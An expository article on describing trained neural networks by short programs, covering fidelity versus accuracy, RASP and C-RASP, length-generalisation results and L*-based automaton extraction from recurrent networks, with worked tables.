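# Synthesising short programs that reproduce the behaviour of neural networks on structured tasks

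## What it means to describe a network by a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

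One way to describe the rule a neural network follows is to find a short program that gives the same outputs. This is realistic on narrow tasks. A network that adds binary numbers, checks whether brackets balance or steers a simulated car may behave much like a dozen lines of code on the inputs that matter. Finding such a program is a problem of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification. Here the specification is the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

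Most of the work concerns recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. At step $i$ it reads the element $x_i$, computes the new state $h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)$ and outputs $y_i = g(h_i)$. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes the positions of a sequence in parallel. In each layer, its attention heads compute weights that determine how much information each position takes from the others.

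### The problem stated formally

Let $N$ be the trained network, $D$ a probability distribution over inputs and $L$ a programming language. The task is to find a program $p$ in $L$, no longer than some limit $k$, that agrees with the network as often as possible:

$$\max_{p \in L,\; |p| \le k} \;\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,p(x) = N(x)\,\big]$$

The probability in this expression is the program's fidelity. When there are too many inputs to list, researchers estimate it by running the network and the program on a sample of inputs and counting the matches. Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, set up nearly the same problem for language models. They assume a hidden function, permission to query it, and a distribution over inputs. They score a program by its "pass rate", the share of held-out inputs on which its output exactly matches the function's.

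The length limit rules out a table that lists every recorded input beside the network's output, which would match perfectly on those inputs but explain nothing. The choice of language also restricts which programs are allowed. $L$ is often a domain-specific language, a small language limited to operations that suit one kind of task. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) fitted programs to a neural network that drives a simulated racing car, and narrowed the language further with a "sketch", a grammar that admits only programs of a certain shape. They treat the language and the sketch together as defining what counts as interpretable.

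Describing a network by a program requires deciding when their outputs match. For a network that accepts or rejects strings, the program matches if it gives the same verdict. A transformer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol). Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, count an input as a match only if the program and the network give the highest probability to the same token at every position that carried a training signal. They set the threshold for a faithful program at matches on 90% of inputs. A steering angle is a real number, so two systems will rarely produce exactly the same one. Verma and colleagues therefore add up the distances between the program's actions and the network's over a set of driving histories, and search for a program that makes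 the sum small.

The distribution $D$ is easy to overlook, but a fidelity figure holds only for a particular network, program and distribution, and it can be much lower on a different distribution. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a recurrent network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The textbook rule for email addresses therefore matches the network on all of those strings. However, the network also accepts "25.net", which the rule rejects because it has no @ sign.

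### Why a program

Interpretability researchers often describe parts of a network in ordinary language. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) object that such descriptions can be ambiguous, and that researchers can't test them by inserting them into the network in place of the parts they describe. Researchers can run a program, so they can compare its outputs with the network's or use it in place of a component.

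It is also readable, at least while it stays short. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues found is a single if-then-else statement. Its input holds the histories of 29 sensors, and it uses two of them, the car's position relative to the middle of the track and the engine speed. A reader can take that in within a minute and can change a threshold by editing one number. (The neural driver may well draw on more than two sensors. The economy is a property of the program.)

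Some programs can also be proved correct. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derived a Python program for binary addition from a recurrent network, then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not only those in the test set. The proof covers the program, and it extends to the network only if the two agree on every input. Sampling cannot establish that, because there are infinitely many inputs.

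One way around the difficulty, and the usual one for controllers, is to discard the network and use the program instead. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues scored below the neural driver, but they completed laps, steered more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred better to tracks not used in the search. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports programs for swinging up a pendulum that did almost as well as the original network. In such work, the program is made to resemble the network only as a way of finding a good controller. Verma and colleagues' search minimises the distance to the network's actions because that is a smoother target than the reward for a whole lap, and it stops when the reward no longer improves.

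### Fidelity and accuracy

We can judge a program by how well it performs the task, which matters for replacing the network, or by how closely it matches the network, which matters for understanding it. These two measures can rank programs in opposite orders.

Suppose a network gives the right output on 950 of 1,000 inputs. Program A is the correct rule for the task, so its accuracy is 100%. It disagrees with the network on the 50 errors, so its fidelity is 95%. Program B matches the network on all 950 correct outputs and 40 of the 50 errors, and gives the right output on the other 10 inputs. Its fidelity is therefore 99% and its accuracy 96%. B describes the network better than A does, even though it is less accurate at the task. Someone who wants to know where the network will fail can use B to predict four in five of the failures, but A is useless for this because it reproduces none of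 them.

A program's accuracy does not determine its fidelity, even roughly. A program with B's 96% accuracy could agree with this network on as few as 910 inputs, if its 40 errors all fell where the network is right, or on as many as 990, if they all matched the network's own errors. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that evaluations of explanations should not use the correct answers, because an explanation should cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

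Many experiments cannot separate fidelity from accuracy because their networks make no mistakes. Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks on which their recurrent networks reached 100% accuracy, and they count a task as solved when the extracted program is also 100% accurate. On such a test set, a program's fidelity equals its accuracy, so the score alone doesn't establish whether the program describes the network or just solves the same task. The case that it describes the network has to rest on how they derived the program.

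LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, modelled only errors. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. A language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and LeGris and colleagues kept an edited version only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or a machine had drawn, so each program they kept has perfect fidelity and zero accuracy on that grid. They found such programs for 49% of the human errors they considered, and for between 51.5% and 62.8% of the errors made by two language models, one of which was run at three levels of reasoning effort.

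Some tasks have no correct answer. Tey and Jiang prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick its favourite of two numbers, and a one-line program that returns the second number matched the model's choice 72% of the time. They report this figure as "accuracy", but it can only measure fidelity, meaning how often the program agrees with the model. They interpret it as a bias towards the more recent item. This is reasonable, since a coin toss would match about half the time, but the program still misses more than a quarter of the choices.

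### Behaviour and mechanism

A program can give the same output as a network on every input but compute it differently. For example, modular addition (adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed third number and keeping the remainder) takes one line in most programming languages. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do it with a Fourier transform (a decomposition into waves), a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. If such a transformer made no errors, the one-line program would have a fidelity of 100% without using a Fourier transform.

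Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and "fidelity" for how well an explanation that can itself make decisions mimics the model's decisions. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found this assumption implicit in much of the literature. One direction holds for a deterministic network, since a program that disagrees with the network on some input can't be carrying out the same computation. Modular addition is a counterexample to the other direction, that the same outputs imply the same process. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and they ask for a measure of faithfulness that allows degrees.

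The ARC programs also show that different programs can fit the same behaviour. LeGris and colleagues recovered a median of two different programs per human error that they could reproduce. In one case, the first program replaces a computed colour with a fixed one, and the second also changes how the rule selects objects. Both produce the same wrong grid, which gives no reason to prefer either program. Responses to further inputs would eliminate some candidates, but the Fourier case suggests that even complete agreement with those responses would not establish the mechanism.

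Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Tey and Jiang measure fidelity but call their goal "behavioral faithfulness", and they credit Jacovi and Goldberg with distinguishing faithfulness to a model's internals from faithfulness to its behaviour. But Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people.

Evidence about a network's mechanism has to come from inside the network. Hayes and colleagues wrote programs for single attention heads and replaced the heads with them, a test known as causal replacement. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. This test ties a program to a particular part of the network, which comparing final outputs cannot do. But a program can still match a head's behaviour without sharing its mechanism. The program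 computes attention weights from the words of the sentence, whereas the head computes them from vectors it receives from earlier layers.

A method's access to a network's internals is separate from the claim it supports. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use the weights or hidden states. Tey and Jiang argue for the black-box approach on the grounds that many deployed systems offer no other access, internal analysis must start afresh for each architecture, and the structures it finds may not correspond to any algorithm a person would recognise. White-box methods have more information to guide their search, and only they can test a claim about mechanism, but they need not make one. Weiss and colleagues inspect a network's hidden states to find strings on which their candidate and the network disagree, but they claim only that the result classifies strings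 as the network does. Huang and colleagues start by rewriting a transformer's weights as a program, so their claim does cover the mechanism.

### A confusing term, and where the methods came from

"Program induction" has usually meant something other than describing a network by a program. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, distinguishes induction from synthesis with a guessing game. Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for the output at 10. If Bob replies "100", he has performed induction, since he mimics the program without revealing it. If he replies that the program squares its input, he has performed synthesis, and Alice no longer needs to test him. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses "program induction" in Kant's sense, for a model that sees examples of an unknown program's behaviour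 and predicts its output on a new input. The network imitates an existing program, which is the reverse of describing a network by a program. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) instead uses the term for recovering a program from execution traces, the records of the states it passes through as it runs.

Program synthesis is older than any of the networks discussed here. Michaud and colleagues trace it to the logician Alonzo Church in 1957. The closest branch to the present subject is programming by example, which *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) describes as a user supplying pairs of inputs and outputs and a system searching for a program that fits them all. When the target is a trained network, the system is not limited to a fixed set of examples, because it can run the network on any input. Work on recurrent networks began with finite automata, machines with a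 fixed number of states that read a string symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. Omlin and Giles extracted them in 1996 from networks with 8 hidden values, and Weiss and colleagues later extracted them from much larger networks by querying the networks systematically. In 2018, Verma and colleagues introduced programs that imitate neural controllers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 2019 successor that searches for a program that stays close to the network's policy and avoids unsafe states. Early work on transformers went from programs to networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how, in 2023, researchers compiled programs in RASP, a family of small languages whose operations mirror a transformer's, into network weights, and others restricted training to weights that correspond to such programs. Michaud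 and colleagues' system MIPS turned the hidden states of recurrent networks into Python in 2024, and in 2026 Huang and colleagues recovered RASP programs from small transformers trained without any such restriction.

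## The languages the programs are written in

The choice of language determines which programs a search can return and affects how long the search takes. For finite automata that read strings of two symbols and have a fixed starting state, there are about a million ways to connect four states and choose which of them accept, and about 312 million ways with five. Adding operations to a programming language also increases the number of possible programs, because each line can take more forms.

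Languages also differ in how briefly they can express the same rule. To check that a string contains more than 1,000 a's, a finite automaton needs 1,002 states, because its current state is its only memory. A language that can count needs only one comparison, #a > 1000. A search limited to short programs could find the comparison but not the automaton, and few readers would recognise the rule in a diagram of 1,002 states.

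### Automata, controllers and Python templates

Finite automata suit recurrent networks because both read a string one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. An automaton for parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's, needs only two states. It switches between them at each a and ignores every other symbol. But no finite automaton can check whether brackets match when the nesting depth is unlimited, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets.

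A network that steers a car reads and outputs real numbers, so a language for controllers needs arithmetic and thresholds. The if-then-else program that Verma and colleagues found for acceleration uses both. Their sketch allows only programs of a certain shape, so the search can miss a differently shaped one that matches the network better.

Python can express any computation, so a template has to restrict the search. For a recurrent network, a natural template is a loop with the same structure as the network, so the search only has to find the update and output functions.

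### RASP

A transformer does not carry a state from one symbol to the next, so automata are a poor fit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) to do for transformers what automata do for recurrent networks. Every value in a RASP computation is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with a row and a column for each position. A program starts with two sequences, the input symbols and their position numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds others from them with a few operations:

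- An element-wise operation works on each position separately. Adding [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] gives [5, 7, 9]. This corresponds to a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own.
- Select compares every position with every other and fills a table with "true" or "false". This corresponds to an attention pattern.
- Aggregate takes such a table and a sequence and, for each row, averages the values at the positions marked "true". This corresponds to the averaging that an attention head performs.

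For example, a program run on the input "hey" can select, for each position, all the positions before it. The first row of the table selects nothing, the second selects position 0, and the third selects positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the sequence [1, 2, 3] with this table gives [0, 1, 1.5]. The first value is 0 because there was nothing to average, and the last is the average of 1 and 2. Another operation, selector width, counts the positions selected in each row. If each letter of "hello" selects all the letters equal to it, the widths are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], which is how often each letter occurs.

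RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A compiler can therefore work out how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run a given program. Weiss and colleagues' program for checking two kinds of brackets independently needs two layers and three heads in total.

However, RASP is more powerful than real transformers appear to be. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, list three strong assumptions behind it. In RASP, attention averages evenly over the selected positions and ignores the rest, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. Select may compare positions with any test, although real attention scores come from multiplying vectors. RASP also assumes that feed-forward layers can compute any computable function. The compiler in *Tracr* (2023), which turns RASP programs into transformer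 weights, handles only a subset of the language and needs a maximum input length.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) argues that RASP includes programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. It defines a narrower version, RASP-L, in which numbers are 8-bit integers and a program can do little with position numbers except compare them or move to the next or previous one. For instance, a program cannot halve a position number to find the middle of the input. The paper presents both languages as restricted Python, in which every line must call one of a few core functions or another program built from them.

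### C-RASP and the bracket program

Yang and Chiang replaced select and aggregate with counting. The result, C-RASP or Counting RASP, has become the standard formalism for studying what transformers of the kind behind current language models can do, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). A C-RASP program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position $i$ of the input. Boolean rules, written $P$, are true or false. Counting rules, written $C$, are whole numbers. The core of the grammar is:

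$$\begin{aligned}
P(i) &::= Q_a(i) \;\mid\; \neg P_1(i) \;\mid\; P_1(i) \wedge P_2(i) \;\mid\; C_1(i) \le C_2(i) \;\mid\; \text{true}\\
C(i) &::= \#[j \le i]\,P(j) \;\mid\; P(i)\,?\,C_1(i) : C_2(i) \;\mid\; C_1(i) + C_2(i) \;\mid\; C_1(i) - C_2(i) \;\mid\; 1
\end{aligned}$$

$Q_a(i)$ is true if position $i$ holds the symbol $a$. The signs $\neg$ and $\wedge$ mean "not" and "and". The term $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$ counts the positions up to and including $i$ at which $P$ is true. An expression with a question mark equals $C_1$ if $P$ is true and $C_2$ if it is false. Other comparisons, such as "less than" and "equals", can be defined from these operations. The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position.

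Counting suits transformers because an attention head that spreads its weight evenly computes the fraction of positions where something is true, which is a count divided by the number of positions. Yang and Chiang use this to prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a transformer with ordinary soft attention that works for inputs of any length. They also prove that transformers whose numbers have fixed precision can be translated into C-RASP.

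Their program for balanced brackets, slightly condensed, has five rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Open}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_{[}(j)\\
\mathit{Close}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_{]}(j)\\
V(i) &:= \mathit{Open}(i) < \mathit{Close}(i)\\
\mathit{Violations}(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; V(j)\\
D(i) &:= \mathit{Violations}(i) = 0 \;\wedge\; \mathit{Open}(i) = \mathit{Close}(i)
\end{aligned}$$

$V$ is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened. The table works through the program on $[\,[\,]\,]$ and on $]\,[$.

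| String | Position | Symbol | Open | Close | V | Violations | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[\,[\,]\,]$ | 1 | $[$ | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| | 2 | $[$ | 2 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| | 3 | $]$ | 2 | 1 | false | 0 | false |
| | 4 | $]$ | 2 | 2 | false | 0 | **true** |
| $]\,[$ | 1 | $]$ | 0 | 1 | true | 1 | false |
| | 2 | $[$ | 1 | 1 | false | 1 | **false** |

The program accepts $[\,[\,]\,]$ because the final counts are equal and no violation occurred. The final counts are also equal for $]\,[$, but the program records a violation at the first position. The violation count never decreases, so the program rejects the string.

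### What C-RASP cannot express

C-RASP and finite automata each cover tasks that the other cannot:

| Task | Finite automaton | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (more a's than b's) | no | yes |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | no | yes |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 4 | yes | yes |
| Parity (an even number of a's) | yes | no |
| Flip-flop | yes | no |

The flip-flop language models a one-bit memory. A string of a's, b's and e's belongs to the language if its last symbol other than e is a b. The symbols a and b write to the memory, and e leaves it unchanged.

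*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves that no C-RASP program recognises parity or flip-flop. C-RASP has no operation for remainders, so an obvious program for parity would list the allowed counts (#a = 0, 2, 4 and so on), but no finite list includes them all. A program for flip-flop has to find the most recent a or b, however many e's follow it, and a simple count treats all earlier positions alike.

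The proof still holds when the language has added rules that test, for example, whether a position number is even, or that look back a fixed distance. These rules help when a string contains only a's, because the position number then equals the count, but the two numbers differ once b's appear among the a's. The limits apply to programs that answer in a single pass. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) gives a C-RASP construction for parity that writes out intermediate steps before answering.

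### The length-generalisation conjecture

These limits matter to people studying trained networks mainly because they match what transformers learn. Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, and transformers achieve it on some tasks but not others. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it is likely when a single transformer can perform the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program can express the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training inputs but fails elsewhere. They suggest as a toy model that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. But they call the conjecture "phenomenological, as opposed to mechanistic", because it predicts how a network will behave without claiming that the network's weights resemble the program.

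Zhou and colleagues tested transformers on seven tasks. Four have short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised well to longer inputs on all four. On the counting task, a network trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100. Zhou and colleagues could not write simple programs for the other three tasks (addition, parity, and copying with repeated symbols), and transformers generalised poorly on them. On addition and parity, the transformers did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

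The more persuasive evidence comes from changing a task so that its shortest program changes. Addition is awkward in RASP-L because a carry moves from right to left while a transformer writes from left to right. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits with letters so the network could match them up, and had it write the answer backwards. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through every digit. With the same labels but the answer in the usual order, which needs a much longer program, the networks did not generalise to these sums at all. A scratchpad for intermediate results helped networks generalise on parity. A scratchpad that no short RASP-L program can compute made it harder for them to find the most common symbol.

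One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers counted a task as hard when they could not find a short program for it. RASP-L lacked a full formal definition, so nobody could prove that no such program existed. Huang, Yang and colleagues therefore used C-RASP. They trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, using lengths up to 50, and measured generalisation at lengths 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 languages, some using rules about position, and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

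They also proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised form of training. For each maximum length $n$, this training picks a transformer that performs the task perfectly up to length $n/2$ and is close to the simplest that does so. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the chosen transformers can implement only a finite number of algorithms. Every wrong algorithm fails at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain.

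Real training does not search for the simplest network, and the theorem does not specify how long the training strings must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no computable function of a program's size gives a sufficient training length. Given any polynomial equation, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, so none can decide whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, and the result follows from this. They note that in practice a network may generalise from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but it eventually gets worse.

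Parity on strings with at most 50 a's is an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. It has a C-RASP program, which checks whether #a equals 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, yet transformers fail to generalise on it. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the program's size. The list of checks grows in proportion to the limit, whereas "more than $k$ a's" needs only enough symbols to write $k$ in binary. They prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. This bound grows polynomially with $k$ for the counting task, but exponentially with the limit for bounded parity. The explanation fits the experiments, but an upper bound cannot prove that bounded parity needs that much data. The example does show why the conjecture has to be about short programs, since a long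 enough list can express almost anything up to a fixed limit.

This evidence concerns which tasks transformers learn. It makes RASP languages sensible to try when describing a transformer that generalises, but it doesn't show whether the network carries out the program. Zhou and colleagues report some evidence from inside their counting networks that these networks do carry out the program. In 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced D-RASP, a dialect for translating trained transformers. They observed that earlier theory had shown that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations, but not that trained ones do.

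### Narrow and wide languages

A narrow language can be unable to express what a network does. C-RASP's comparisons are linear, so it can test whether a string has more a's than b's, but no C-RASP program can test whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's for strings of every length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained on this task, and on versions with third, fourth and fifth powers, scored between 94% and 97% on a generalisation test. A search limited to C-RASP could not return the rule that generated the training data. It might still return a program faithful to the network, since a network that is wrong on several per cent of strings may be following an approximation that linear comparisons can express.

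Wider languages avoid this problem but are harder to search and to check. A standard procedure can decide whether two finite automata accept the same strings, but Yang and colleagues proved that no such procedure exists for C-RASP. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) shows that existing model checkers, which test a program's properties automatically, can still decide some cases.

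A wide language also contains more programs that fit the same data. Suppose a researcher queries a network only with strings of at most 50 a's, and it accepts exactly those with an even number. The two-state parity automaton fits these answers, and so does the C-RASP program that lists the even counts up to 50. The automaton accepts a string with 52 a's, but the list rejects it. A search through C-RASP alone might return the list, and the researcher would not learn that a simpler rule exists. A search through a language that contains both might return the automaton because it is shorter, but its shortness is not evidence about this network. Only queries with more than 50 a's can distinguish the two programs, and if the network is a transformer, the answers may well rule out both.

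## Learning a finite automaton by questioning the network

Several automata often fit the same set of recorded outputs. As Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The problem becomes much easier if the algorithm can choose which strings to ask about. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed how to identify exactly any regular language, meaning any language that some finite automaton recognises. Her algorithm, L*, needs a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the algorithm presents a string and the teacher says whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes an automaton and the teacher either confirms it or returns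 a counterexample.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav were, as far as they knew, the first to use a trained recurrent network as the teacher.

### The observation table

L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending, and each cell records whether the network accepts the combined string. Two beginnings lead to the same state if every possible ending gives the same result for both, and L* checks this with the endings collected so far. The upper rows give the states, and the lower rows extend each upper row by one symbol to give the transitions.

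The table defines an automaton once it is closed and consistent. It is closed if every lower row matches some upper row, so that every transition leads to a known state. It is consistent if, whenever two strings have matching upper rows, their rows still match after the same symbol is appended to both strings, so that a transition does not depend on which string led to the state.

Take a network that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string, written ε, as the only upper row and the only column. The lower rows are then 0, which the network accepts, and 1, which it rejects. No upper row has the verdict "reject", so the table is not closed. L* moves 1 to the upper part and adds its extensions, 10 and 11:

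| Part | Beginning | Verdict with ending ε | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | accept | even |
| Upper | 1 | reject | odd |
| Lower | 0 | accept | even |
| Lower | 10 | reject | odd |
| Lower | 11 | accept | even |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two upper rows differ. Its hypothesis is the two-state parity automaton described earlier, with 1s in place of a's. This took five membership queries, and a correct teacher would confirm the hypothesis.

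Now suppose the network has a flaw and rejects every string with more than two 1s. Its answers to the five queries are the same, so L* reaches the same hypothesis, which is now wrong. A counterexample is 1111, which the hypothesis accepts and the network rejects. In Angluin's version of the algorithm, 1111 and all its beginnings become upper rows. Rows 1 and 111 both hold "reject", but adding a 1 to each gives 11, which the network accepts, and 1111, which it rejects. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding the ending 1 as a column. The same problem then arises between ε and 11, and the ending 11 resolves it:

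| Beginning | Ending ε | Ending 1 | Ending 11 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject | accept | no 1s |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject | one 1 |
| 11 | accept | reject | reject | two 1s |
| 111, 1111 | reject | reject | reject | three or more 1s |

The new hypothesis has four states and matches the network on every string, including those the network gets wrong. The version of L* that Weiss and colleagues present immediately adds a suffix of the counterexample to the table as a column. The table's upper rows then always differ from one another, so the algorithm needs no consistency check.

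If the language is regular and the teacher can answer equivalence queries, L* finishes in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Answering the equivalence query

Researchers can easily answer a membership query by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard to answer this way, because each run only shows whether the network accepts one string, and there are infinitely many strings.

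Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the hypothesis with a second automaton built from the network's hidden states. The method is not purely black-box because it uses the hidden-state vectors, but it does not use the weights that produce them.

To build the second automaton, Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden states into a finite number of regions and follow a procedure that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. It starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol and notes the region in which the new hidden state falls. Each region becomes one state of the automaton. The first hidden state to reach a region determines whether that automaton state accepts and where each symbol leads from it. The procedure stops following a path when it returns to a region already visited. Weiss and colleagues call the resulting automaton an abstraction of the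 network.

They then explore the abstraction and the hypothesis in parallel, looking for two kinds of conflict. In the simpler kind, the network and the hypothesis classify the string read so far differently. That string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the table.

In the other kind, two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region of the abstraction but to different states of the hypothesis. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits its table, so no two of its states are equivalent, and some ending $s$ must separate these two. The hypothesis therefore accepts one of $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$ and rejects the other, while the abstraction accepts both or rejects both. At least one of the automata is wrong, so the method runs the network on both strings. If the hypothesis disagrees with the network on either string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both,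 the region contains hidden states that the network treats differently. The method then splits the region using a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, and restarts the comparison.

For the even-1s network, there is at first a single region, which contains the hidden states for both ε and 1. The hypothesis assigns these strings to different states, "even" and "odd". The network accepts ε and rejects 1, as the hypothesis predicts, so the region must be split.

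The comparison can fail on the flawed network. If the hidden state for 11 falls in the same region as the one for ε, the exploration stops there, and the abstraction also has two states. The automata then agree, and the method accepts the wrong hypothesis without trying 1111. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee equivalence to the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that this is because both automata are only hypotheses about the network.

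Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against stopping too early. The first split cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which creates up to 1,024 regions, while each later split adds only one. They also test each hypothesis on a few extra strings, such as one that the network accepts and one that it rejects. When they removed both precautions in an extended version of the paper, most runs stopped at about two states, although the target automata had five or ten, and average fidelity fell to between 54% and 75%.

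The method cannot add states that the network's behaviour does not require. Each counterexample is a string on which the network and the hypothesis disagree, so each state in the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's behaviour.

### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network with learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps. On the Tomita languages, seven small languages that earlier extraction work had used as a benchmark, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. They then generated random ten-state automata over three symbols, trained two-layer GRUs on them and gave each extraction 30 seconds. If time ran out, they kept the last hypothesis. Each row of the table covers three networks:

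| Hidden size | Time (seconds) | States extracted | Fidelity, length 10 | Fidelity, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30, 30, 30 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 11 on average | 11, 10, 11 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 30, 30, 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 99.9% |

Larger networks did not lead to larger automata. The method reached agreement on exactly the target language in 36 of the full set of 54 experiments, which also included LSTMs, five-state targets and five-symbol alphabets. One run stopped too early, with a two-state automaton for a five-state target, and the average fidelity of its group of three runs was only about 93%.

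Earlier methods fixed the regions before extraction began. Omlin and Giles divided every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. With only two intervals per dimension, a network with 50 hidden values has $2^{50}$ regions. On the networks in the table, this approach did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, which groups similar hidden states together. Clustering matched their method on GRUs trained on five-state automata, but on LSTMs its average fidelity ranged from 65% to 98%, compared with 88% to 100% for theirs. They could not explain why clustering worked so much better on GRUs.

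### Networks with perfect test scores

The method also found errors that test sets had missed. The LSTM trained on email addresses wrongly accepts "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem". The method found "25.net" in 1.6 seconds, but it did not find a useful automaton for this network. After 178 seconds, its hypothesis had 134 states and its fidelity on the training strings was close to chance.

Another LSTM learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with lower-case letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the task, which needs only seven states. This automaton has a fidelity of 100% on the test set. The comparison with the abstraction continued, and 85 seconds later it found "aca11", which the network accepts although it contains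 no digit above 1. At the 400-second time limit, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and on at least 99.9% of the random strings at each length tested.

The 118-state automaton is a better description of the network than the seven-state one, though the smaller automaton is the better program for the task and 118 states are too many to take in at a glance. A GRU trained on simple lists of items in square brackets, again with perfect scores, led to a 441-state automaton and accepts the malformed list "[[,]". In such cases the automaton's size shows that the network has not learned the simple rule, and that what it has learned has no short description as a finite automaton, or at least none that the method found in the time allowed.

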